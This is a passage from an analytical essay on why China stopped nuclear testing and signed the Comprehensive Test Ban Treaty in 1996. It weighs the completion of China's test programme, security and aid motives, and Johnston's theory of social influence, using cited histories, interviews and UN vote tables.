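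The calculation exaggerates the change somewhat, because the 25 months begin and end with a test. The gaps between tests, a fairer measure, averaged 8.7 months over the whole programme and 5 months at the end, so the final rate was about 70 percent higher than the average. China had tested at almost exactly the final rate before, since Gill and Medeiros themselves mention nine tests in 38 months between 1975 and 1978. They also cite as a sign of haste that China had never before tested in July or August, but Lewis's list includes a test in August 1990.

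Overall, China did not test faster than usual after the designers' report. At its long-run average rate, it would have conducted 13 tests in the 110 months from June 1987 to July 1996, and it conducted 13. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Nuclear Testing and Warhead Development* (1997) also described the rate of China's testing as stable. But the tests were unevenly spread, with two from 1987 to 1989, five from 1990 to 1993 and six from 1994 to 1996.

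A slow start is compatible with the 1986 plan, since designers need time to prepare a new warhead before testing it. Ray reports that a small group proposed a new type only in early 1989. The rush came later, when governments were negotiating the treaty in Geneva. American intelligence agencies linked the rush to the treaty at the time. *U.S. Intelligence on Russian and Chinese Nuclear Testing Activities, 1990-2000* (Richelson, 2006) includes some of their declassified reports, among them a joint memorandum titled "Racing against a Comprehensive Test Ban". So China set a date for the treaty that left time for its tests, and then hurried to finish them by that date.

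France did much the same. In June 1995 it announced a final series of eight tests. It carried out six of them by January 1996 and signed the treaty that September.

### Signs of a planned end

In early 1994 Chinese officials said that "five or six" tests remained in the current series, and six followed. In October 1994, when four were left, an arms control official told reporters that China needed "a few more". After the test of June 1996, the government announced that it would conduct one more, and it did. These forecasts came from the government that controlled the tests, so their accuracy shows that China had a schedule and kept to it.

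The State Department memorandum of February 1994, which predicted that China would stop testing in 1996, said China was carrying out an accelerated series of tests to satisfy "the military's minimum requirements for strategic forces modernization". It said the United States was unlikely to talk China out of its next test, but recommended protesting anyway for consistency.

Weapon scientists were discussing an end to testing even earlier. In June 1993 a delegation from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, travelled to Beijing to talk about a ban with Chinese experts. Paine and Norris (1993), in *Test Ban Discussions in Beijing, June 1-4, 1993*, record that they had arranged the visit with Hu Side. Hu had drafted the 1986 report and was now deputy director of the Ninth Academy, which designs China's nuclear weapons.

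China also seems to have completed a fixed list of tests in 1996. In April 1995 *Jane's Defence Weekly* reported that China planned three tests for 1996. Seismologists recorded only two events, but the one in June reportedly consisted of two bombs exploding together. Lewis suggests that China may have combined them because of international pressure to stop testing. If so, the pressure reduced the number of separate tests but not the number of bombs China exploded.

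In public, Chinese officials gave a broader reason for the tests, telling the Los Angeles Times (1994) that China had the fewest warheads of the nuclear powers and needed to test to close the technological gap. A handful of further tests could not close the gap with a country that had carried out more than a thousand, but they could prove one or two new designs. Christopher Bellamy, the defence correspondent of the *Independent*, reported in 1995 that Western experts believed China was still committed to a ban and was using its last chance to develop smaller warheads.

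The evidence that China planned to end its tests is strong, but it is less clear that the test programme determined the year. Lewis connects the promise of October 1993 to the successful test that month, but Qian Qichen had already mentioned 1996 to the American secretary of state in July. The 1992 American law had also singled out September 1996. China may have chosen the year because it suited the weapons scientists, or it may have told them to be ready by a year that others had chosen.

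### What China still could not do

In *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy* (1997), Sun Xiangli, a physicist at the institute that Deng and Yu had directed, compared how mature the nuclear powers' weapons programmes were and how well each power had prepared for an end to testing. Sun concluded that the ban would constrain China more than any of the others. Sun worked in the weapons complex and so had some reason to emphasise the sacrifice, but the test totals support the same conclusion.

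Sun's conclusion is compatible with China having finished the tests it needed. Both China and the United States had completed their lists of tests, though China's list was much shorter.

The first difficulty is that warheads age, and engineers eventually have to replace parts, sometimes with ones made in a different way. China's newest designs had each been tested in only a few explosions, so its scientists had little data for modelling the effects of such changes.

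The ban also rules out nuclear tests of a warhead's safety. A fire or crash could set off a warhead's explosives at a single point, and designers want to be sure that this would produce almost no nuclear yield. According to Schneider, the American standard allows at most one chance in a million of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. A National Academy of Sciences panel under John Holdren reported in 2002 that tests of this kind of safety involve yields below 0.1 tonnes of TNT. Even explosions that small break the zero-yield rule. China may have included some safety work in its tests of the 1990s, but it could not lawfully run such tests on any later design.

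The ban does most to prevent new types of warhead. Holdren's panel listed what a country could achieve with tests of different sizes. A country limited to subcritical experiments could develop only simple, bulky and inefficient fission weapons. With tests of up to one or two kilotons, it could partly develop the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon. It would generally need tests above 20 kilotons to develop and fully test new thermonuclear designs.

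China had reasons to want new warhead designs. In 1997 the Congressional Research Service wrote that more advanced weapons could be useful against threats including American missile defences, which might cancel out much of China's existing force. Sun regarded American and Russian compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defences, as critical to reducing China's concerns. China had also stopped producing plutonium for weapons around 1990. Lewis points out that it might need more efficient warheads to enlarge its arsenal from the existing stock, and the ban made these harder to develop. Zhang describes work on another warhead, which would have combined the new oval first stage with a larger yield. If China had not finished it by July 1996, the ban stopped a project already under way.

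Kulacki heard this complaint in 2002 at the institute in Beijing, from a scientist who had played a key part in the tests. The scientist told his colleagues that the two nuclear superpowers had wanted the treaty to lock in their advantage over China. Kulacki agrees that China would learn more than the superpowers would if testing resumed, because a country learns less from each test as it accumulates data. Deng and Yu had started from the same premise in 1986.

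### Did China have stolen American designs?

China might have needed fewer tests if it had American data. In May 1999 a US House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox claimed that China had stolen classified information on every warhead then deployed on American intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. The most important of these warheads was the W-88, a compact and powerful warhead for the Trident submarine missile. The committee also thought China might have obtained computer codes from American weapons laboratories.

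An intelligence estimate from 1984 had already described Chinese nuclear espionage. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, responded to the Cox Report by releasing that estimate in *DIA Scoops Cox Report* (1999).

China's government published a rebuttal in July 1999, denying that China needed to steal anything and stating that Chinese scientists had mastered first the neutron bomb and then miniaturisation on their own in the 1970s and 1980s. Ray's history partly supports this. The scientists began research on the neutron bomb in 1977, and by the end of 1984 they had shown that the principles of both technologies worked. But "mastered" is too strong for miniaturisation if it means having a weapon ready to deploy, since the Central Committee did not approve the plan to complete one until 1986.

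Gill and Medeiros think that stolen data could have given China more confidence in the reliability of its new warheads. They add that the Chinese rebuttal leads to a similar conclusion. Whether China stole the technology or developed it alone, by 1996 it had progressed further than most Western analysts assumed, and its leaders could feel safer about ending the tests.

Later reviews focused on whether China could use such information without testing. Holdren's panel concluded in 2002 that China would need more tests to develop a lighter and more efficient warhead like the W-88. American intelligence agencies judged in December 2001 that trying to do so without tests would be costly and would "encounter significant technical hurdles". General John Shalikashvili, who reviewed the test ban for President Clinton, wrote in January 2001 that the treaty would make it harder for China to put several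 warheads on a mobile missile. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, said in 1999 that no country would stockpile a weapon based on another country's computer codes, and that the theft would do no harm if China did not resume testing. These assessments don't establish what China stole, but they do suggest that secret documents were a poor substitute for tests.

Zhang's findings suggest that the reviews of 2001 and 2002 may have underestimated what China had completed before the ban. He estimates that the "535" was 80 percent as efficient as the W-88, and that the "5×5" was 90 percent as efficient as the W-76, another American submarine warhead. A warhead of 95 kilograms would also make it much easier to put several on one missile. Schneider suspects that the two weapons are Chinese versions of the American ones, but Zhang largely denies that espionage brought China significant benefits.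 The weapons' similar performance does not show who is right, because competent designers facing the same physical limits may independently reach similar results.

### Why sign as well as stop?

The test programme explains much about the timing. China would not accept a treaty before 1996, decided how many more tests to carry out, completed them and announced its moratorium on the day of the last one. This sequence would be hard to explain if the leadership had agreed to stop only at the last moment, under pressure from abroad. The programme also explains why the armed forces could tolerate the ban, since they had received at least the minimum they had asked for.

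Having finished its tests would better explain why China stopped testing than why it signed the treaty. China declared a moratorium in July 1996 and could have stopped there, as India and Pakistan did after 1998 with far fewer tests behind them. Instead, it signed the treaty in September, which added a legal duty.

The fact that China completed its planned tests also does not explain why it planned so few. Chinese weapon scientists could have proposed more work, and Sun's comparison shows that they had more to learn than foreign scientists did. Someone above them decided that one or two new warheads would be enough. Lewis attributes this to a belief among China's leaders that a small force able to survive an attack was enough for deterrence, even if American and Russian weapons were more refined. On that view, further tests had some military value, but less than what China could gain by giving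 them up.

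## What did China stand to gain or lose in security and money?

The Natural Resources Defense Council's *The Comprehensive Test Ban* consists of notes that American visitors took at the Beijing meeting of June 1993 on what their Chinese hosts thought a test ban would bring. The Chinese participants gave their own opinions, partly through an interpreter, and Christopher Paine, who edited the notes, was campaigning for a ban. But the notes are a rare record of how people inside China's weapons programme weighed a treaty before their government had publicly promised one.

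### Holding back the American and Russian laboratories

Chen Xueyin, a senior weapon scientist, told the visitors that a ban could keep more states from acquiring nuclear weapons and keep the nuclear powers from developing new types of warhead. He expected it to mainly restrain the nuclear powers, because a state can build a crude fission bomb without testing it but needs tests for an advanced thermonuclear warhead. He also thought governments would gradually lose confidence in untested weapons and find it easier to give them up.

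How much China would gain depended on how large an explosion the treaty still allowed. Ray Kidder, a retired physicest from the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, told the meeting that 1-kiloton tests would let scientists develop battlefield weapons and work on directed-energy weapons. Richard Garwin, another American physicist, added that people were already talking about battlefield weapons of 5, 50 and 500 tons. Chen agreed that tests below a kiloton could matter a great deal militarily. A treaty that allowed such tests would have let the Americans go on developing some new weapons, so a ban on nuclear explosions of any size was worth more to China.

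In the short run the ban changed little for the United States. Garwin told his hosts that Americans saw no need for new types of weapon, and Paine expected the number of types in the American arsenal to fall from 16 or 17 in 1987 to about six in 1996. The treaty's value to China was longer-term, since it would restrain a later American or Russian government that wanted new warheads. Lewis similarly describes the bargain as China accepting restrictions in exchange for a general improvement in the international security environment.

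### The cost of a frozen balance

Chen complained mainly that a ban would "only freeze" an unequal situation. By his figures, the United States and Russia would still deploy 3,000 to 3,500 strategic weapons and 5,000 to 7,000 tactical ones in 2003, even after the two reduction treaties they had signed. Those treaties did not limit warheads in storage, so he thought they mostly moved deployed weapons into reserve. He objected to a ban that limited other countries while one state preserved its superiority.

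The Americans would also keep the advantage of their much larger test record. Garwin described how a laboratory could go on training designers under a ban by having them calculate the result of an old test without seeing the record, then compare their answer with the actual result. The United States had data on about 90 weapon types for such exercises.

Garwin also argued that while a state with a large stockpile may want warheads that last 30 years, a state with a small one can save money by rebuilding an old design every ten years. On this view, China could maintain its existing deterrent at a bearable cost, even if its scientists learned much less than the Americans did.

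The freeze would become more dangerous for China if the United States built missile defences. According to Lewis, the US government funded only research and development on a national missile defence until early 1999, when it budgeted money for deployment. China's leaders could see this risk when they signed in 1996, but they could not know how large it would become.

The scientists wanted all the nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Du Shuhua, who spoke on verification in 1993, said that China could consider stopping its tests by a fixed date in return for this promise. He and Chen both thought it mattered more than a test ban. In October 1994 a senior Foreign Ministry official still called American opposition to the promise the biggest obstacle to the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Plans 'a Few More' Nuclear Tests* (1994). China signed without the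 promise. The closest it got was an agreement between Presidents Clinton and Jiang in June 1998 that their countries would not target nuclear weapons at each other.

Either China's leaders cared less about the promise than the scientists and diplomats claimed, or they saw enough other benefits. Lewis thinks China's preparations for a ban, which began in the mid-1980s, reflected its leaders' belief that the threats they faced had declined. A government that is less afraid of attack has less reason to insist on compensation. Without that change, the treaty would have looked like a bad deal for China's security, since the losses were fairly certain and the main gain depended on what other governments might want to build years later.

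### India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

India gave China a more specific reason to want a ban. The two countries had fought a border war in 1962. If Chen was right about what tests are needed for, a ban would have left India able to build simple fission bombs but not reliable thermonuclear warheads. Paine made this argument directly to the Chinese, saying a ban could "suppress India's nuclear weapons potential".

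The Natural Resources Defense Council's notes don't record any Chinese reply to Paine's point. But when George Bunn, an American arms control lawyer, asked why China wanted such strict verification, Du Shuhua answered that India had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had already carried out a test. So the Chinese were thinking about India well before the dispute in Geneva over which states had to ratify the test ban.

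Worry about India does not easily explain why China signed, because India had already refused to. Pakistan, which had the same worry, would not sign until India did. China accepted a duty not to test while India remained free to, and India tested in May 1998. Because the treaty could not enter into force without India's ratification, China would not be fully bound while India stayed out, but this requirement did not limit India.

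Signing the test ban was of some diplomatic use to China. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, the United States and China began drafting a Security Council resolution together that condemned the tests and called on both countries to join the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Medeiros recounts in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (2001). China could hardly have made that demand convincingly if it had rejected the test ban itself. The benefit did not last, as the United States opened talks with India in late 1998 and China grudgingly followed some months later.

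The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave China another reason to support the ban. As one of the five recognised nuclear powers, China benefited when the treaty kept other states from joining them. Many states without nuclear weapons wanted a test ban in return for extending the treaty indefinitely, which its members agreed to do in May 1995. Medeiros reports that China at first called only for a "smooth" extension, a word vague enough to leave its options open, and then worked behind the scenes to win over non-aligned countries.

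Chen had doubted that a test ban would do much to stop proliferation. He pointed out that South Africa and Israel had built small arsenals without tests, and argued that a government that felt threatened enough would do the same. Garwin agreed about crude weapons but thought a ban would still have great political influence. Even if Garwin was right, concern about proliferation can explain only so much of China's decision to sign, because China got the Non-Proliferation Treaty extension it wanted sixteen months before it signed the test ban. Refusing to sign would have broken faith with the states that had agreed to the extension, and might have weakened that treaty later, but it would not have undone the extension.

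### Japanese aid

Japan, a major source of cheap finance for China, used its aid to protest against China's nuclear tests. Gill and Medeiros list this among the foreign pressures behind China's signature. Lewis doubts that outside pressure mattered much. He found no evidence that China's leaders felt it, and the Chinese participants he asked denied that it had been a significant factor. The table lists Japan's measures, as Gill and Medeiros describe them, alongside China's actions.

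| Date | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| October 1993 | Promises a treaty no later than 1996 | |
| May 1995 | Tests | Suspends grant aid |
| August 1995 | Tests again | Parliament protests; government freezes grants for the rest of the year |
| July 1996 | Tests for the last time and declares a moratorium | Considers suspending loans but takes no action |
| September 1996 | Signs the treaty | |
| Late 1996 | Begins loan talks with Japan | Begins talks on a package of about $5.3 billion for 1996–98 |
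| March 1997 | | Announces that it will restore grants |

Japan cut its grants to China but never stopped its low-interest loans, which made up most of its official funding. The loan package for 1996–98 came to nearly $1.8 billion a year. China had to repay this money, so it gained only the saving on interest, but for a government building power stations and railways, the loans were still worth much more than the grants.

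The timing is also evidence against aid as the reason China decided to sign. In June 1994, a year before Japan suspended any grants, The Christian Science Monitor's *Use China's Bomb Test to Start New Talks* said Beijing was clear that it would sign a treaty and would keep testing until then. That October, the Foreign Ministry official quoted by the Los Angeles Times said that China had made "a political decision" not to test after signing. After the grants stopped, China kept testing, in August 1995 and in June and July 1996.

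Aid may have affected smaller choices. Gill and Medeiros mention analysts who believed that China called off a test in the autumn of 1995 partly to avoid a further aid cut. Beijing also had a reason to keep its word in the summer of 1996, since backing out could have put new loans at risk. The loan talks began soon after China signed, possibly as a reward, though this was the fourth such package and the two governments might well have negotiated it around then anyway. On this evidence, Gill and Medeiros are right to count aid as a pressure, and Lewis is right that it did not produce the decision.

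### Did Washington offer to share test simulations?

French diplomats suspected that China and the United States had reached a private understanding before the negotiations started, according to a French report of December 1993 cited by Lewis. A later commentary in *The Japan Times*, citing a *New York Times* report, said that William Perry, the American defence secretary, had visited Beijing in 1994 and offered China computer simulations of nuclear tests in exchange for its signature.

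Perry raised the subject in Beijing in October 1994. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., China to Share Details of Military Plans* called it an offer to share computer technology that simulates nuclear tests. Perry was more cautious in remarks the newspaper quoted a few days later. He told reporters that the two sides had discussed "the possibility of exchanging information in that field", and that this would be a good step as far as it did not compromise security. His statement confirms first-hand that the Americans suggested an exchange, but he did not mention a transfer of software or say that the exchange would be in return for signing.

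The Chinese official who spoke to reporters that week was interested but doubtful. He expected states without nuclear weapons to object that the nuclear powers were helping one another improve their arsenals. The offer did not change China's timetable, and Perry's hosts told him they would keep testing until 1996.

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes a visit to China's weapon scientists earlier that October by Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos. One of his colleagues gave them a talk on maintaining a stockpile without tests. Their list of eight possible fields for cooperation included computational physics, shock waves and laser fusion, all of which are useful to a weapons laboratory that can no longer test.

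Hecker wanted to begin with scientific research, but the State Department restricted the programme to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials. US officials worried about espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Joint projects began only in 1997. The most important, a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, covered how to guard and account for nuclear material. In the 1980s the United States had even turned down a Chinese request for help with the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead.

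Simulated tests were therefore something Perry was willing to talk about, and the cooperation that his government approved afterwards did not include them.

### Development before warheads

Zou Yunhua, the officer on the Chinese delegation, gives a broader material reason in *China and the CTBT Negotiations*. Economic development had long been Beijing's first priority, she writes, and China needed a peaceful environment to concentrate on modernising. It had steadily subordinated its military build-up to that aim. This argument holds even if the treaty brought China no particular payment. Each further test would improve China's warheads a little, but it would also alarm its neighbours and irritate the countries it traded with and learned from. Once China had carried out the most useful tests, the trouble caused by further testing outweighed the benefit.

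Good relations also helped Chinese science. Hecker says that in 1981 Vice Premier Fang Yi asked Louis Rosen, who ran the large accelerator at Los Alamos, how China could catch up with the West. Rosen advised him to send several hundred of the brightest young scientists abroad every year, for at least a year each. Fang then asked whether Rosen would take some of them, and by the late 1980s researchers from several Chinese institutes were working at the accelerator.

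This explanation fits the long run of events better than aid or simulations do. China began preparing for a ban in the mid-1980s, while its leaders were opening the economy and moving money away from the armed forces. The explanation accounts less well for the details. A government that put calm above everything else would have stopped testing when the other nuclear powers did, but China kept going until its series was complete. The wish for calm also doesn't explain why China accepted a treaty. Lewis observes that a moratorium alone would have relieved most of the international pressure without the prospect of inspections. He uses this against the idea that China signed for its image, but it counts just as much against the argument from development.

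It is also hard to separate this motive from concern for reputation, because a government that wants foreign investment and peaceful borders has a practical reason to appear cooperative. Zou herself lists development alongside China's wish to "meet the trend of the modern world", and both would lead China to sign a treaty that most other countries wanted. It might help to know whose opinion mattered most in Beijing. A leadership concerned mainly with growth should have listened first to Japan, the United States and the Central Asian neighbours who were protesting about the test site, and one concerned with China's standing should have given more weight to the many developing countries that had little to offer economically. In its July 1996 statement, China credited the appeals of states without nuclear weapons, but it would have been unlikely to say publicly that it was stopping its tests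 for the sake of Japanese loans, even if that was the reason.

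## Did China sign because of status and social pressure?

A government may accept a limit because refusing would make other governments think less of it. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks this is why China signed the test ban. In *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments* (2001), he argued that scholars of cooperation between states had neglected socialisation, the process by which members of a group come to behave as the group expects. In *Social States* (2008), he applies the idea to China's part in security institutions between 1980 and 2000, and tries to explain why a state would cooperate when this does not serve its material power.

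### Praise, shame and belief

Johnston describes three processes, which David Ambrosetti (2010) summarises in a review also titled *Social States*. In one, mimicking, a newcomer to an institution copies the other members because it does not yet know the rules. After China joined the Conference on Disarmament in 1980, its Foreign Ministry built up a group of arms control specialists, who learned to write working papers and argue in technical terms instead of making speeches.

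Persuasion has a deeper effect because it changes what officials believe about what works or what is right. Johnston's example is the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue among Asia-Pacific states. He thinks taking part in it convinced Chinese officials that states in the region could do better by working together than by fending for themselves.

Johnston attributes China's signing of the test ban to social influence, in which a government complies to win other governments' praise and avoid being shamed by them. The government must care about its standing with them, but it need not change its mind about the issue. Rosemary Foot, another reviewer of the book, points out that behaviour can match a group's norms without any change of belief. Social influence could therefore lead China to sign the test ban even if a Chinese general thought it was a mistake.

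Gill and Medeiros describe a small case in which praise seems to have worked this way. In November 1995 China published a white paper on arms control, three months after the ASEAN Regional Forum encouraged its members to explain their defence policies. Foreign governments welcomed the paper more warmly than many Chinese officials had expected. Many Chinese diplomats then began calling for a fuller paper, which appeared in 1998.

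The test ban is a harder case than a white paper, which requires little sacrifice. Social influence can explain the signature only if China gave up more by signing than it gained in security or money, since otherwise self-interest would be enough. China must also have cared about the governments that wanted the treaty, and refusing to sign must have meant being visibly alone. Its position should have moved toward signing as its isolation grew, and officials should have worried about China's image in private, not only mentioned it in public.

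### Johnston's case

Johnston argues that the treaty required a sacrifice because the armed forces wanted to complete their nuclear programme and would lose out by stopping. Sun Xiangli's comparison of the nuclear powers supports him. Although China had finished its planned tests, it gave up the ability to test, which its weapon scientists wanted to keep.

Apart from Japan's freeze on grants, foreign governments used few rewards or threats to get China to sign. The United States had applied stronger pressure in an earlier dispute, when the Reagan administration stopped easing its controls on technology exports to China in October 1987 because China had sold Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran. By March 1988 China had privately promised to stop exporting the missiles in return for the United States resuming the easing of those controls. Gill and Medeiros describe no such bargain over the test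 ban.

Johnston also considers whether China signed to improve its relations with Washington. He compares the signing with China's firing of missiles towards Taiwan in the same period, which a government that wanted to appease the Americans would have had good reason to avoid. Ambrosetti doubts the comparison and suggests that other parts of the Chinese state may have pushed for the launches, perhaps with a domestic audience in mind.

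According to Johnston, Chinese diplomats looked for compromises that would spare their country harsh criticism and preserve its image as a "responsible" major power, especially after non-Western states condemned its nuclear tests of 1993 to 1996. Gill and Medeiros think China's leaders decided to sign for the country's international image, but also for possible long-term gains in security. They write that the treaty had near-universal support among developing countries and the other nuclear powers, and that China had to live up to decades of its own disarmament rhetoric.

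According to Ambrosetti, *Social States* draws on more than 120 interviews with Chinese participants and with practitioners from North America, Japan and Singapore. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, says the interviews took place from 1996 to 2001 and were all anonymous. The total is for the whole book, so only some of the interviews can have dealt with the test ban. Readers also can't tell how close any interviewee was to the decision.

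### How isolated was China?

Two United Nations General Assembly votes in late 1995 show how isolated China was. One was on a text, UN General Assembly (1995), that "strongly deplores all current nuclear testing" and urges states to stop at once. The other was on a text with a paragraph calling for the test ban treaty to be ready for signature by the start of the Assembly's next session, in September 1996. Both texts went first to the First Committee, where all member states discuss disarmament. The table takes the November vote on testing from United Nations (1995) and the other results from the United Nations press release *Assembly Strongly Deplores All Nuclear Testing, Urges Immediate Halt* (1995).

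| Date | Text | For | Against | Abstaining | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November, First Committee | Halt to testing | 95 | 12 | 45 | Against |
| 17 November, First Committee | Deadline for the treaty | 161 | 0 | 1 | Abstained |
| 12 December, General Assembly | Halt to testing | 85 | 18 | 43 | Against |
| 12 December, General Assembly | Deadline for the treaty | 166 | 0 | 1 | Abstained |

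The UN library's record of the UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (1995) lists the December vote on testing as 86 to 18, with 44 abstentions. The delegates of Oman and Cape Verde said during the meeting that they had voted by mistake, which may explain the extra vote in favour and the extra abstention.

China was in the minority on testing, but Britain voted with it in November, and the United States and Russia abstained. Between the committee and the Assembly, the testing resolution lost ten supporters and gained six opponents. On the deadline, however, China was alone. It was unwilling to promise a date but even less willing to oppose one openly, so it did not vote against the deadline paragraph and let the Assembly adopt the resolution as a whole without a vote.

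China's delegate explained its vote against halting tests with arguments that should have appealed to poorer countries. He said that imperialists had repeatedly invaded and occupied China, that nuclear powers had threatened it, and that no other country's nuclear weapons protected it. He also said China had averaged one test a year for thirty years. The real figure was about 1.4, and China had tested twice in each of the previous two years.

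He also told the committee that China would stop testing once the treaty entered into force. Eight months later China stopped without waiting for that. In between, France carried out its last test, in January 1996, which left China as the only country still testing as the talks neared their end. Social pressure would explain this change well. However, more than two years earlier, American officials had seen signs that China planned to stop in 1996, so China may have changed only what it said in public.

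The concessions in Geneva are open to the same doubt. Most came after French testing had ended, as Johnston's theory would predict, but they also fit Lewis's view that China had been stalling.

### Protests from Central Asia

China's test site at Lop Nor is in the far west of the country, and the governments of Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan complained about it from 1994 to 1996. The Soviet Union had already carried out hundreds of nuclear tests in Kazakhstan, at Semipalatinsk in its north-east. According to Gill and Medeiros, officials of the three countries lodged formal protests about environmental damage, and people demonstrated at the Chinese embassies in their capitals. All three countries voted for the November resolution, and Kyrgyzstan and Mongolia were among its sponsors.

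Reuters reported on 5 July 1996 that President Jiang Zemin had publicly said China "fully understands the concerns of Central Asian states" about the possible effect on the environment, but that there was no evidence of harm. Despite Lewis's doubts about outside pressure, Jiang at least knew of these protests and thought they deserved an answer. The protests did not change the schedule, and China carried out its last test 24 days after the Reuters report.

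The three republics had been independent for less than five years and had few means of punishing China, so their protests are a fairly clear example of criticism without material force behind it. But China also had practical reasons to want calm on its western borders, which makes it hard to tell whether it wanted its neighbours' approval or just good relations with them.

### France tested through the criticism too

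France drew more criticism than China did after resuming its tests in September 1995, so if criticism could make a nuclear power stop testing, it should have worked on France. In the UN's summary of the November debate, only the American and Chinese delegates mention Chinese tests. Pacific countries led the criticism of France. The Marshall Islands' delegate spoke of the burden that every test in the Pacific would add, and Papua New Guinea's delegate called such testing aggressive and intolerable. Joëlle Bourgois, speaking for France, said that the draft resolution's sponsors were really targeting French policy. In December her colleague Alain Dejammet called the text "unfounded, unfair, pernicious and useless".

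The criticism also came from France's closest partners. Of the other fourteen members of the European Union, ten voted for the November resolution, three abstained, and only Britain sided with France. France continued testing until late January.

China behaved much the same way. It tested once or twice a year throughout the negotiations (Johnson 2013, *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*) and carried out its last two tests when no other country was testing. Shame did not lead either government to interrupt a test series that its weapon scientists thought they needed.

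Both governments then signed the treaty on the day it opened. Social influence could still have contributed, because defying critics during a year of tests is much easier than defying them permanently, and a refusal to sign would have come up again at every disarmament meeting. The French case does not show how much this mattered to China, because France had carried out more than four times as many tests and gave up less by signing.

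### Can officials' talk of image be trusted?

Johnston and Lewis both interviewed Chinese participants but heard different things. Johnston concluded that China signed out of concern for its image, while Lewis's sources played down outside pressure.

The wording of the question may explain some of this. An official might resent the suggestion that foreigners had pushed China into signing, but agree that China had wanted to act as a responsible power. Both could describe the same motive, but only the second is flattering. Johnston's interviews also began in the year China signed, when officials had good reason to present the decision favorably. According to Olson, Johnston acknowledges that the secrecy around Chinese security policy makes such research difficult. An internal record of the leaders weighing China's image against further tests would be better evidence, but China has not published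 one.

In its July 1996 moratorium statement, China credited the appeals of states without nuclear weapons. The statement is also poor evidence of why China stopped testing, but it does show that the government wanted those states' approval.

Ambrosetti objects to Johnston's theory more fundamentally. He does not accept that concern for reputation and the pursuit of power are separate motives, because leaders can turn a state's good reputation into material resources. He also thinks Johnston pays too little attention to how power helps produce collective disapproval.

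The November vote illustrates that second point. The twelve states that voted against halting tests were China, France, Britain, Monaco and eight African countries formerly under French rule. Before the vote, the Marshall Islands delegate appealed to developing countries that he said "a certain country" had threatened with a loss of aid. He did not name the country, but the votes suggest he meant France. If he was right about the threats, the count understates how many governments disapproved of testing.

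### Why developing countries mattered

The same list shows that China had little support among the countries it claimed to speak for. The only other developing countries that voted against the resolution were the eight African states, which had reasons to side with France. India, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa voted for it, and so did Cuba, Vietnam and China's ally North Korea. Pakistan abstained, objecting that the text praised states that had stopped after many tests and deplored only those still testing. China could have made the same argument, but Pakistan still did not vote with China.

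Criticism from these governments was awkward for China, which had told them since 1963 that it wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and that the superpowers were the obstacle. China could dismiss a complaint from Washington as an attempt to protect the American lead, but it could hardly say that about a complaint from Mexico or Indonesia, which had no nuclear weapons and wanted none of the five powers to test.

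China also needed these countries' votes. They had helped the People's Republic take over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, and in the 1990s China relied on them to defeat Western resolutions about its human rights record. Ambrosetti's objection has some force here, because leaders who feared losing the respect of developing countries also feared losing their support, and no evidence from 1996 separates the two.

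Western criticism over human rights had much less effect. Alan Wachman, a political scientist at Tufts University, argues that attempts to shame Beijing aroused indignation and national pride. China answered with angry white papers and made gestures of compliance, but he finds little evidence of lasting change. Johnston discusses this case and China's refusal to sign the 1997 treaty against landmines. According to Ambrosetti's summary, Johnston attributes China's indifference partly to the weakness of the criticism. The contrast suggests that shaming works better when a government can't dismiss the critics as rivals. But it does not prove this, because political reform would have threatened the Communist Party's rule, while ending nuclear tests did not.

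### Caught by its own promises

*Coercive Engagement*, a study of American policy towards China, explains the same facts differently. It accepts that the treaty put China's weapons programme at a disadvantage and that the United States neither threatened nor paid China to sign. But it rejects socialisation as the cause and instead credits "rhetorical coercion", in which critics hold a government to commitments it has already made in public until it has no respectable way to refuse.

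The social influence explanation assumes that China's leaders valued the group's approval, while rhetorical coercion requires only that they disliked being caught in a contradiction in front of others. The dispute over yields shows how that could happen. China had publicly demanded the strictest rule, although other delegates expected it to want a looser one if the rest of the P5 did. Once France and the United States accepted zero yield, as China had demanded, it lost its best public reason for holding out. The 1993 promise to conclude a treaty by 1996 constrained China in a similar way.

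This explanation fits the negotiations better than Johnston's because it does not depend on what Chinese leaders felt. But it probably gives Washington too much credit. In November 1995 the United States abstained on the resolution against testing and said it would have preferred more moderate language. Non-nuclear governments pressed China hardest in that vote.

India is a problem for both explanations. It had called for a test ban since 1954, and in 1995 it voted both for a halt to testing and for the treaty deadline. It still refused to sign, despite its own past speeches, disapproval from developing countries and being almost alone in the Assembly's final vote. China signed, although *Ascending Order* (2022), a book about rising powers and status, describes it as having been the "biggest potential spoiler" when the Conference agreed to negotiate in 1993.

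Signing had different implications for the two countries' status. China could protect the position it already held by joining as one of the five recognised nuclear powers. India would have been accepting a lower position, because it would have joined without that rank and given up the tests it needed to become a fully armed nuclear power.

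## Which explanation fits the evidence best?

Much of the evidence on China's signature fits more than one explanation. A government finishing a test programme would have tested quickly before the deadline and then made concessions in Geneva, but so would one that expected to be shamed into stopping. Telling the explanations apart requires evidence that fits only one of them.

China may have signed because it had finished its tests, stood to gain materially or cared about its standing. Jeffrey Lewis prefers a fourth explanation. He thinks China's leaders believed a small nuclear force was enough to deter an attack, so a limit on new warheads meant giving up less than outsiders assumed. The table shows what we would expect to find if each explanation were right.

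| If China signed because... | Timing | Concessions in Geneva | Argument in Beijing | Other treaties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it had finished its tests | Signs when the series ends | Gives way as the last test approaches | Weapon scientists agree to stop | Accepts limits on work it has completed |
| it gained security or money | Signs once rivals are bound or a payment is agreed | Trades each concession for something | Officials argue about gains and losses | Accepts limits that also restrain rivals |
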